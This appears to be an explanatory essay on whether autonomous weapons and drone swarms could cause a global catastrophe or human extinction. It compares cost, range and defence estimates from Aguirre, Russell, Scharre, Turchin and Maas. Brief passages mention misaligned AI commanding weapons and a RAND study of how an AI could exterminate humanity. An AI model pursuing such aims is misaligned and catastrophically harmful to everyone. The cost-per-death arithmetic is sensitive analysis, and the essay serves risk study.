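# Could autonomous weapons threaten human survival? Feasibility, timelines and the comparison with biological and chemical weapons

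## What autonomous weapons are and what it means to threaten humanity

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. Dozens of navies have for years used simple autonomous guns that shoot down missiles in the last seconds before impact. Cheap drones and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have since raised the question of whether autonomous weapons could, within decades, kill enough people to endanger humanity. Researchers, disarmament officials and campaigners disagree on this, partly because they disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon and how many deaths amount to a threat to humanity.

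### Defining the weapon by its function

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, gives the most detailed definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, sound or radar reflections. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not choose which object or person will trigger a strike, and probably will not know when or where it will happen.

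This sequence doesn't require AI. A landmine is an autonomous weapon because it uses the pressure of a foot or a wheel as a crude target profile. Other examples are the guns that protect ships from missiles, the systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers agreed by consensus on a similar description of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers weapons and components that together, without intervention by a human operator, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts that this settles much. In a modern network,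 one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may fire, so the parts that make up "the weapon" can change from one attack to the next. Sari adds that because the description depends on what a system can do, a distant sensor that merely could feed into such an attack might count as part of the weapon.

Four other technologies often appear under the same heading, and a person may still choose every target in all of them.

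- A remotely flown drone, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, carries cameras and missiles, while a crew on the ground watches the video and decides whether to fire.
- Terminal guidance is on-board software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. An operator marks a truck on the screen, jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drone still hits that truck. The ICRC leaves this kind of "locking on" outside its definition because a human picked the truck.
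- A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Twenty drones that divide a valley among themselves, search it and send pictures to an officer who approves each strike form a swarm without being an autonomous weapon. A thousand drones with a thousand separate pilots are not a swarm at all.
- Advisory AI helps commanders plan and has no weapon attached. During the Gulf War of 1991 the US military scheduled its transport with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. Its sponsors claimed that this one program had repaid thirty years of military spending on AI, according to Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who wrote a book chapter on military AI at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

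These categories describe how people use a weapon, so the same weapon can fit more than one. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told reporters in August 2026 that several existing weapons can work either by remote control or autonomously, according to UN Geneva's briefing summary (2026). A photograph of a drone, or even its wreckage, may therefore not show whether a person approved the strike. Any count of "autonomous" attacks in a current war is uncertain for the same reason.

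### Why weapons aimed at people matter most

*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, sorts autonomous weapons into three classes by whether they target people, crewed military equipment and installations, or other autonomous weapons. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

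Weapons that attack crewed tanks, ships or bases worry him less. Their targets are far more likely to be lawful, and if the weapons work very well, the damage falls on an enemy's armed forces. Armies would also respond by removing the crews. A weapon that can only recognise tanks can kill only about as many people as there are in and around tanks, however many of the weapons a state builds.

Weapons that attack other autonomous weapons range from harmless to very dangerous. Hardly anyone objects to automatic guns on ships, but a highly effective shield against ballistic missiles could take away the other side's ability to retaliate, on which nuclear peace depends. Aguirre also fears that opposing machines would react to each other too fast for people to step in.

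Anti-personnel autonomous weapons are designed to attack people, so they have billions of potential targets, most of them unarmored and unguarded. This is why Aguirre classes some of these weapons as weapons of mass destruction. The term traditionally covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, but he extends it to any weapon that lets one person directly kill very many others without an army to carry out the orders.

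The ICRC also distinguishes weapons that target people from those that target objects, but for a different reason. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A warship remains a military object between the weapon's activation and its strike, but a soldier can surrender or fall wounded within seconds, and a weapon using a generalised target profile is unlikely to detect the change. This argument concerns lawful conduct, so it would hold even if such a weapon killed only a handful of people. The ICRC addresses scale mainly by warning that armed groups, criminals and terrorists could acquire the weapons.

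Most current use falls on the safe side of that line. The ICRC found that, apart from mines, militaries generally use autonomous weapons only against objects, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can call off an attack. The class of weapon that matters most for a catastrophe therefore has the least record of use, so forecasts about it have to rely on assumptions.

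### How many deaths make a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A global catastrophe is less severe, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold for it. Maas and colleagues quote an early and influential definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which 10,000 deaths would probably be too few, while 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would qualify even if some region escaped unharmed. Maas and colleagues set their own threshold at one million deaths, occurring over minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world, so a million deaths in a single city would not qualify.

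The exact threshold for a global catastrophe rarely matters for asteroids or engineered pandemics, because the scenarios researchers discuss usually involve hundreds of millions of deaths. Maas and colleagues point out that it does matter for military AI, where scenarios may involve hundreds of thousands of deaths, or a few million. Two people could agree on every fact about a drone attack that killed three million people across a continent and still disagree about whether it was a global catastrophe.

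The table sets these thresholds beside some scenarios from Aguirre's essay. The shares assume a world population of about 8 billion.

| Event | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Drone massacre on the scale of a city (Aguirre's example) | 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| One 100-kiloton nuclear warhead on downtown San Francisco (Aguirre) | 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Global catastrophe (Maas and colleagues) | 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
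| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | 10 million | 1 in 800 |
| Large nuclear war, first year (Aguirre) | 1 to 7 billion | 1 in 8 to 7 in 8 |
| Extinction | about 8 billion | everyone |

Ten massacres of 100,000 people would kill a million, but killing everyone alive would take 80,000 massacres of that size. An attacker who killed a million people every day would need about 22 years. Even the top of Aguirre's range for nuclear war leaves roughly a billion survivors. A collapse without recovery has no fixed death toll because it depends on whether the survivors could rebuild, which makes it much harder to estimate than a massacre. Evidence that a swarm could destroy a city's population is therefore relevant to the top rows of the table but has very little bearing on the bottom one.

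### Direct and indirect routes

One of the two ways autonomous weapons could contribute to a catastrophe is by killing people directly. Whether they could kill millions depends on how many a state or group can build, how many get past the defences, and whether anyone would want to use them that way.

Military AI could threaten humanity indirectly by making another cause of mass death more likely, above all nuclear war. Autonomous weapons could do this even if they did not target people, and so could an advisory program that misread a radar signal during a crisis. Aguirre uses a short calculation to show why even a small effect might matter a great deal. He multiplies the rise in the probability of war by the deaths the war would cause, which gives the expected extra deaths, an average across all possible outcomes. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few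 decades run from about 0.5 to 20 percent. He supposes that autonomous weapons raise that chance by a tenth of its value, or 0.05 to 2 percentage points. Multiplied by 1 to 7 billion deaths, this gives between 500,000 and roughly 150 million expected deaths.

The spread is enormous, and the increase of a tenth is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. But the calculation shows that a weapon can kill few people itself and still be very dangerous by the indirect route.

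### Biological and chemical weapons

Comparisons with biological and chemical weapons depend on how the harm from each spreads. Biological weapons cause disease with organisms such as bacteria and viruses, or with the toxins that organisms produce. Some of these organisms pass from person to person, so an outbreak can keep growing long after the release and far from it. Others, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax, sicken the people exposed but rarely spread from them to others. Chemical weapons poison people who inhale or touch the agent, and the harm stays near the place of release.

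Autonomous weapons are closer to chemical weapons than to contagious biological ones in that each further death takes further munitions. Aguirre's sketch of a drone massacre assumes that half the drones fail, so killing each person takes two. A contagious disease can keep killing without further munitions because its victims infect others. Bostrom and Ćirković's example of an event with 10 million deaths was an influenza pandemic. Treaties of 1972 and 1993 prohibit biological and chemical weapons outright, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

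### The debate in late 2026

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, as UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. With no treaty in sight, they issued a second joint appeal on 25 August 2026. They wrote that the world was now "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines that target humans autonomously. They based the appeal on harm to civilians, the loss of human control and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible, and did not forecast deaths in the millions. The same day, Gisel said there was no confirmed evidence that fully autonomous weapons had targeted people, though he saw developments heading that way. In November the existing treaty's member states gave their experts two more years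 of talks, Anews reported, and left open whether any rules would be binding.

The literature contains five positions on the larger danger, and some writers hold more than one. Aguirre and others expect swarms of anti-personnel drones to become weapons of mass destruction. Others reply that swarms alone could not end humanity, however many people they killed. Maas and colleagues think the greater catastrophic risk is that military AI could help start or escalate a war between nuclear powers. A fourth group sees the danger in advanced AI commanding the weapons, particularly misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The fifth position is that biological and chemical weapons should take priority.

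## The case that drone swarms will become weapons of mass destruction

The best-known defenders of this position are the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Their argument starts from the number of people that mass killing usually requires. An AI researcher wrote in The Conversation in 2021 that anyone who wanted to do great harm once had to persuade an army to follow orders, then train, feed and pay it. Remotely flown drones reduce the number of people needed only a little, because each drone in the air still needs a pilot. If drones find and attack people by themselves, one person can launch as many as they can obtain.

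### What changes when nobody flies the drone

Russell calls this property scalability, a term from computing. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), his example was Google, which answers billions of queries a day by running many computers and can double its service by buying twice as many. An attacker could likewise buy a couple of hundred thousand autonomous drones instead of a handful, without recruiting pilots.

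Zachary Kallenborn, who studies terrorism and unconventional weapons, argued that militaries will want to remove the operator because nobody can follow fifty drones in a battle. A security guard can watch fifty video feeds of empty corridors, but in a battle everything moves and the enemy is hiding. The size of a swarm therefore depends on how much the drones can do alone. Militaries also have a reason to do without a radio link because an enemy can jam it.

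Diplomats first took up autonomous weapons in 2014 largely because they worried that the weapons would hit civilians by accident. Russell (2022) has come to think that this focus was a strategic mistake. He granted in the interview that better software should reduce such accidents. The objection therefore weakens as the technology improves, while the argument from scale grows stronger because better software also makes a deliberate massacre easier.

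Autonomous weapons can attack without human operators, but people still have to build, store, move and launch them. Russell had heard that a large military drone can need up to 15 people to launch, maintain and fly it, but he thinks a small organisation could manage drones the size of a pizza box. Even if manpower no longer limited the size of an attack, money, industry and defences still would.

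### Aguirre's cost estimate

Aguirre put a price on such an attack in 2020. He supposed that near-future factories could make small armed drones for 100 dollars each, that half of them would kill someone, and that delivery would double the cost. The cost of each death is then:

price of one drone × 2 for delivery ÷ share of drones that kill

With his numbers, each death costs 100 × 2 ÷ 0.5, or 400 dollars. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and 40 million dollars. The price is his guess about mass production, and he cites no trial to support the success rate, so either could be worse for the attacker.

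| Price per drone | Share that kill someone | Cost per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
| $500 | 50% | $2,000 | 200,000 | $200 million |
| $100 | 5% | $4,000 | 2 million | $400 million |
| $500 | 5% | $20,000 | 2 million | $2 billion |

A lower success rate raises both the attacker's costs and the number of drones to make, hide and launch. The 500-dollar rows keep Aguirre's assumption that delivery doubles the cost of each drone. If delivery still cost only 100 dollars a drone, the 2,000-dollar figure would drop to 1,200.

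Aguirre compares his estimate for drones, 400 dollars per death, with the cost of a nuclear strike. A warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of the billions a state spends on development. In his San Francisco example, one warhead kills 200,000 people and injures another 400,000. A 10-million-dollar warhead would cost 50 dollars per death, and a 100-million-dollar warhead 500 dollars. He calls the drones just as cost-effective because his estimate falls between these figures. At a 5 percent success rate, the drones would cost more per death than most warheads, and at 20,000 dollars per death they would cost more than any of them.

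The comparison is different for a government with no nuclear programme. If it had to spend, say, 5 billion dollars before it owned a warhead, the first 200,000 deaths would cost 25,000 dollars each, more than in any row of the table. Drones could attract buyers who cannot afford nuclear weapons, even if the drones work far less well than Aguirre assumes. Existing nuclear powers would gain little extra killing power from them.

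He also treats the success rate as fixed, so that twice as many drones kill twice as many people. A sceptic commenting under the essay disagreed, arguing that the cheapest tiny drones fly only about 100 metres, while consumer drones that fly for kilometres cost several hundred dollars or more. Most people in a city are also inside a building or vehicle, and the first explosions would warn everyone else. Later drones would therefore kill fewer people each, raising the cost per death. Aguirre replied that the sceptic assumed little progress in attack while assuming that somebody would protect every soft target. Neither had measurements, so 50 percent and 5 percent are both guesses about what would happen once people in a city knew they were under attack.

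### Why Aguirre expects people to use them

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Aguirre thinks people would show less restraint with autonomous weapons, partly because these weapons can discriminate between targets. Unlike a nuclear explosion, a drone could in principle select people by uniform, face, language or apparent ethnic group. Aguirre grants that a responsible government could use this ability to spare children and the wounded. He fears that it would also ease the conscience of people planning a massacre, who could tell themselves that they were killing only those who deserved it.

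The weapons would also leave property intact. Russell pointed out in the interview that an attacker gains little from a radioactive crater, while a city with working industry is close to the ideal prize. He imagined a swarm over a metropolitan area the size of New York killing a small, selected part of the population to demonstrate power, then staying to control everyone else. Such an attack might kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb but would threaten a similar number.

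Aguirre replied to the sceptic that the victims would find it harder to trace the attack to its source, and that the attacker would risk less money and fewer lives. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, in *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons*, had warned of cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands anonymously. The sceptic asked whether any drone attack had gone unclaimed. He added that uncertainty about whom to blame might slow a crisis down, because a government could not retaliate at once.

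Kallenborn also doubted that drones make governments much more willing to fight, because militaries watch closely for deliberate escalation. Russell gave Pakistan as a counterexample, saying the United States carried out drone strikes there in places where it would never have sent troops.

A 100-dollar drone is unlikely to have all these attractions. Picking out a particular face or uniform takes better sensors and software than attacking anyone who moves. Choussat (2026) reported in July that fist-sized airframes and software for tracking people were already in use at the front in reconnaissance drones and semi-autonomous weapons. He argued that a weapon meant for civilians needs less autonomy than one that must tell a camouflaged enemy from a friend. If he is right, the cheapest swarms will be the least able to discriminate, and the selective killing that Aguirre thinks people would find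 easiest to justify will cost more than he estimates.

### Kallenborn's classification and its limit

Russell has met a lot of resistance to calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction, because many officials reserve the term for the four traditional kinds of weapon. Kallenborn disagrees with those officials on historical grounds. He says the most authoritative definition comes from early United Nations discussions, whose participants named those four kinds but expected that others might one day deserve the same treatment.

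He thinks traditional weapons of mass destruction have two properties in common. They do great harm, and their users cannot control that harm. Wind, for example, can carry a chemical agent from soldiers to civilians. In a large swarm, a drone that mistakes a civilian for a soldier can pass the error to 10,000 others, with too few people watching to catch it. Even a very low error rate could cause many deaths when so many drones attack at once.

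Aguirre also calls drone swarms weapons of mass destruction, but for nearly the opposite reason. He defines the term by how much killing one person can direct, while Kallenborn considers swarms dangerous because they can do things their users didn't intend. These are separate risks, and better targeting software would increase the risk of deliberate mass killing while reducing the risk of accidental mass killing.

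Kallenborn thinks a million drones could match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but he cannot imagine a swarm matching Tsar Bomba, the largest thermonuclear weapon ever tested, and he agrees that nuclear weapons should remain the higher priority. His figure of a million drones allows a rough check on Aguirre's cost per death. The engineer Robert J. Marks, in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), puts the deaths in Hiroshima at 146,000. If a million drones killed that many people, about one in seven would succeed, and at 100 dollars a drone each death would cost nearly 700 dollars. That is more than three times Aguirre's figure but still well below the worst rows of the table.

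Kallenborn thinks swarms of that size, working together in the air, on land and at sea, would probably spread only to the most advanced militaries, such as those of China, Russia and the United States, and perhaps to a few middling powers such as Turkey. He favours calling them weapons of mass destruction partly because governments could extend UN Security Council Resolution 1540 to cover them. The resolution already obliges states to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons away from armed groups.

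### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

Russell and the Future of Life Institute brought the argument to a wide audience in November 2017 with *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film. In it, a company executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge, and boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of Congress and student activists. At Aguirre's later estimate of $400 a death, $25 million would pay for 62,500 deaths, half the population of a city of 125,000.

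Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. He answered the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. In the opening, which his institute reproduces as CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". He accepted that the underlying technology existed. His quarrel was with four assumptions, which Mind Matters quotes:

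- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
- There is no effective defence against such drones.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands.
- Terrorists are able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reprints long extracts from their reply. They answered the claim that states lack a motive by citing the Switchblade, an American drone with a wingspan of 0.6 metres. It was already mass-produced as an anti-personnel weapon, and an army could easily use it against civilians. They also cited a 2016 test in which three US fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones that flew as a group. They expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller and cheaper, and production to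 rise steeply once a single operator could launch thousands.

Neither example was a mass-killing weapon. The Perdix drones carried no arms, and the Switchblade needed a working radio link. But a stockpile built to fight soldiers could later be used to murder civilians, so the reply does not depend on a government setting out to do so. Events since then have supported Russell and his co-authors more on production than on autonomy. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre said there were tens of thousands of drones on the front lines in Ukraine. He said that people flew most of them remotely and that the drones did not really work together. He thought cooperative swarms would probably arrive over the next several decades.

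Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or net small drones, and that even chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Russell and his co-authors answered with the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Few governments have had a stronger reason to develop countermeasures, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties the British defences were at most 1.5 percent effective, lower than at the start. This is good evidence that urgency alone doesn't produce a working defence. It is weaker evidence against chicken wire, which protects people without bringing anything down. Britain shot down few of the bombers and survived the Blitz partly because people had shelter.

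The two sides were closer on terrorism than the titles of their articles suggest. Scharre thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can stop them from driving cars into crowds, but he denied that they would obtain military-grade drones in bulk. Russell and his co-authors replied that mass-produced drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles. ISIS's 2015 budget of about 2 billion dollars would probably have bought millions of them if they had been for sale on the black market, but Scharre disputed that terrorists would be able to get them.

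Russell made a stronger case for it in the 2021 interview. He said that about 75 million Kalashnikovs are in private hands and that companies already advertise autonomous drones, whereas no company sells biological or chemical weapons. Kallenborn replied that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had resources of perhaps a billion dollars and still failed to make biological weapons. He expected simple quadcopters to spread easily, but not sophisticated swarms. Aguirre had already narrowed the claim in his 2020 exchange with the sceptic. He agreed that small states that make or buy the weapons pose a far greater risk of attacks with more than a thousand casualties than terrorist groups do, although he expected some weapons to leak from states to terrorists.

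Russell and his co-authors argued that terrorists would not have to coordinate an attack on such a scale themselves, because the weapons would be autonomous. A state can send tens of thousands of soldiers, but an armed group can match those numbers only with weapons that need no operators. Drone attacks so far have been much smaller. Kallenborn recalled that ISIS used some 300 drones in a single month during the battle of Mosul. Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* describes an attack on a Russian base in Syria, at about the time of the reply, by 31 homemade drones costing around 200 dollars each. Killing 100,000 people, as in Aguirre's scenario, would take more than six thousand times as many drones.

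### Cities and humanity

Almost all of this exchange concerns attacks on cities or on groups of people whom an attacker has singled out. Terrorist access is the clearest case, and the number of deaths a group could afford to cause depends heavily on the disputed success rate, which affects the cost per death. At $400 per death, the entire ISIS budget for 2015 would pay for 5 million deaths, above the one-million threshold that Maas and colleagues use for a global catastrophe. At $20,000 per death, it would pay for 100,000 deaths, the scale of a massacre in one city.

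The motives of states matter on both scales. Killing ten million people would cost 4 billion dollars at Aguirre's price and 200 billion at the highest price in the table, and a major power could afford either over several years. But the attackers that Aguirre and Russell describe want to seize a city, eliminate an ethnic group or frighten a population into obedience. An attacker with any of those aims wants some people left alive, at least its own.

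Defence also looks different at the two scales. A surprise attack might overwhelm a single city before anyone had put up even simple defences such as nets. An attack on humanity would have to continue long after the surprise had gone, against people who had learned to hide and governments that had begun to adapt. The only evidence in the exchange about a long campaign is the Blitz, which lasted nine months.

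Only the argument from scalability applies to humanity as a whole. If Russell is right, a shortage of willing killers would no longer limit the number of deaths. Production, range, shelter and resistance would still limit it, and an attack on everyone alive would have to overcome those limits in villages and on remote islands as well as in cities.

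## The case that drone swarms alone could not end humanity

In 2018 Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation, tried to work out how many drones it would take to kill everyone. He concluded in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that swarms alone could cause extinction only under very specific conditions, and that this was unlikely. Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms could kill even a million people in the near future.

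### Turchin's cost model

Turchin began with a model that he called oversimplified, because it left out both defences and the attacker's motives. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion and assumed that a self-destructing drone kills at most one person. Small drones with cameras then sold for as little as 30 dollars on Alibaba, a Chinese trading site. If every drone killed someone, the bill before delivery would be:

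10 billion people × $30 = $300 billion

Turchin considered this sum out of reach for terrorists and superpowers alike. The largest military projects, such as new American nuclear submarines, cost more than 100 billion dollars over several years, so he took 100 billion as the ceiling on what a superpower might spend. With one drone for each of 10 billion people, that allows 10 dollars per drone.

He thought mass production could bring the price of a drone down to 10 dollars, and perhaps eventually to 1 dollar. He gives the price at which swarms become a global risk as 10 dollars in some places and 1 dollar in others. The difference matters a great deal because the price determines how many drones can fail.

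| Price per drone | Drones for $100 billion | Share that must kill someone to reach 10 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| $100 (Aguirre's estimate) | 1 billion | impossible |
| $30 | 3.3 billion | impossible |
| $10 | 10 billion | 100% |
| $1 | 100 billion | 10% |

If each drone costs 10 dollars, every one has to succeed, a success rate no weapon has ever achieved, while at 1 dollar each, nine out of ten can fail. These figures exclude delivery costs. If delivery doubled the total cost, as Aguirre assumed, the drones would have to cost half as much to allow the same failure rates.

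Even so, price is the weakest of the barriers. The original figure of 300 billion dollars is only three times the ceiling Turchin chose, and he accepted that governments spend more in dangerous times. An argument based on cost alone also becomes less reassuring as drones get cheaper.

### Reaching everyone

Range is a harder problem. Small drones in 2018 could fly for about ten minutes, or one to two kilometres, so they would need carriers, which Turchin expected to cost even more than the drones. He thought better engines might extend the range to about 1,000 kilometres, and doubted that swarms with a shorter range could threaten the whole world. Solar-powered drones would not run out of fuel, but he estimated that they would spend most of their time recharging and travel about 10 kilometres a day. They might take years to cross a continent and could not cross an ocean.

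At 100 grams each, a billion drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes, a load Turchin thought only large cargo ships could carry. His full 10 billion would weigh a million tonnes. By comparison, the American air-launched test he cited used 103 drones.

Turchin wrote that billions of people would have no real protection, because nobody can live in a basement for more than a few days. This argument holds only if the drones keep working for longer than that. The sceptic who debated Aguirre under the heading *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* had cheap battery-powered drones in mind. He expected an attack to end within minutes, so that most people could wait indoors, and he pointed out that people under bombardment become good at this. Turchin assumed drones that could operate for days or even years, waiting for targets in all weathers, though he admitted that machines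 with moving parts might break down sooner than a smartphone.

Military defences add little to Turchin's estimate of the number of drones needed. He supposed that a few million people are in bunkers, warships and other well-defended places, and that killing each of them would take hundreds of drones. This adds about a billion drones, a tenth of the total. He also expected defences to lag behind, because defenders respond to weapons that already exist. Missile defence, for example, appeared decades after the missiles and is still expensive and unreliable. A medieval fortress was worth its price because it stayed useful for decades, but a new kind of drone could make a defence obsolete within a few years.

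Defences do not have to be good to prevent extinction. If an attacker can afford only one drone per person, nets that stop one drone in ten would leave about 800 million people alive.

Somebody would also have to want everyone dead, or set off such an attack by mistake. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) expects groups willing to cause a global catastrophe or extinction to be rare. Even Aum Shinrikyo, one of his examples, planned to spare its own several thousand members.

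Turchin's conclusion therefore depends mostly on range, endurance and motive. Even if drones were free, an attacker would still have to get them to every inhabited place and keep them working there, and would need a reason to do so.

### The last survivors

Killing the last survivors would take far more time and resources per person than killing the first victims. A ship anchored off a large port could have millions of people within range of its drones. The same ship might have to sail for a week to reach an island where fifty people live, and then search the island for anyone in hiding.

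ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that to cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to be unable to learn about the threat and respond to it. This is why researchers disagree about whether even enormous disasters would cause extinction. Some believe that part of humanity would survive an asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

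In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, describes how a team he led looked for ways an AI could deliberately exterminate humanity. The team started from the hypothesis that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out. It examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, but not drones. It found that even launching all of the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000, would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would spare more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

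By his numbers, an attacker using drones could miss no more than one person in a million, which would leave 8,000 survivors out of 8 billion. Those survivors might still die out if they were scattered in tiny groups that never found one another, but an attacker could hardly count on that.

Vermeer's team considered a combination of engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat, but found that an attacker would still have to kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The killing would have to continue after society had begun to collapse, so the AI would have to operate without human support. A human attacker using drones can't do that, because the workers who build, repair and transport the drones have to stay alive and would themselves be survivors.

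Beckstead (2015) points out that submarine crews and isolated peoples who prefer to be left alone already serve as refuges to some extent. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Brian Green proposed using military submarines more deliberately for this purpose. They wrote that nuclear submarines can supply their crews with energy, oxygen, fresh water and perhaps even food for years. Turchin was more cautious in his paper on drones, where he wrote that submarines could stay submerged for six months or more and warned that underwater drones might hunt them.

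Turchin and Green argue in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that islands could protect people from many smaller risks, notably biological ones, but are vulnerable to tsunamis and to diseases carried by birds. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) think some island nations in the Southern Hemisphere could survive a nuclear winter and help restart civilisation. A nuclear winter is the cold and darkness that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun.

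This research only partly supports the argument about drones, because most of the catastrophes it covers do not involve an attacker hunting for survivors. An island's climate may protect its people from a nuclear winter, but not from an attacker who knew they were there and had a ship to spare. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) lists isolation and self-sufficiency among the qualities of a successful refuge. Isolation still makes killing the last survivors harder, though not impossible, because the attacker has to make a separate journey to reach each small group.

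Turchin accepted that a few people on submarines and remote islands might survive a drone attack, but added that they would have to rebuild civilisation from scratch. If they failed, the result would still be an existential catastrophe. The difficulty of killing the last survivors is therefore a strong argument against extinction but a much weaker one against permanent collapse.

### Four conditions and a 1 percent estimate

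Turchin turned the common objections to his scenario into conditions. If drones are too expensive, for example, then swarms become a global risk only if drones get much cheaper. He summarised the result in four conditions:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, arrives late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing.
- Factories can make drones for less than a dollar each.
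- Defences against drones develop more slowly than the drones.
- Militaries build swarms as strategic offensive weapons that can kill civilians.

Turchin included the condition about AGI because he expected much more capable AI to overtake swarms as a danger. Swarms would matter in their own right only if such AI came at least several years after a chip small enough for a drone could run software as capable as a self-driving car's. In 2018 he expected that chip to take at least 5 to 10 years. The condition about military posture requires an unusually hostile world, with a cold war between the great powers, a third world war, or lawless fighting across much of the planet like that seen in failed states.

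He then put the chance of extinction through drone swarms at 1 percent. He gave no calculation or time period, and it is unclear whether the figure accounts for the chance that his conditions are never met.

Small changes in the assumptions would greatly change Turchin's 1 percent estimate. If the four conditions are independent and each has a one-in-three chance of being met, the probability that all four hold is 1.2 percent. If each has a one-in-ten chance, the probability is 0.01 percent. In reality the conditions are linked, since an arms race in swarms would also make drones cheaper, and this raises the combined probability. But even if all four held, somebody would still have to order or accidentally trigger an attack on everyone. The estimate is therefore useful mainly as a sign that Turchin considers the scenario unlikely but worth attention.

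Turchin worried much more about swarms used alongside other weapons in a world war than about swarms alone. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, drones would kill people who were spread out or lightly protected, and disease could spread to remote populations that no army had targeted. He thought none of the three was likely to cause extinction alone. If swarms killed nine people in ten, about 800 million would remain, and he expected humanity to survive. But if a war had also contaminated the land and destroyed industry, the survivors might lose the technologies they depended on, and civilisation might never recover.

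This combination weakens the argument from the last survivors. Disease may still reach an island too remote for drones, and a bunker that keeps out disease may be a nuclear target. Turchin gave no probability for such a war and said only that military robots were much more likely to contribute to a collapse than to cause extinction by themselves.

### Whether swarms could kill a million people

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) argues that drone swarms will probably not cause a global catastrophe unless political, economic or technological conditions change. Its threshold for such a catastrophe is a million deaths across several regions, which is far short of extinction.

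Maas and colleagues' most concrete argument was about production. In 2019 the defence information company Janes estimated that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones but only 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. At Aguirre's success rate of 50 percent, killing a million people would take 2 million drones, a thousand times the number of attack drones in that forecast. Consumers bought far more drones, about 5 million in 2020, and were forecast to buy 9.6 million in 2030. Maas and colleagues accepted that a global catastrophe might become possible if all the commercial factories switched to making weapons. Even with a full year's production at the 2020 level, one drone in five would have to kill someone for the death toll to reach a million.

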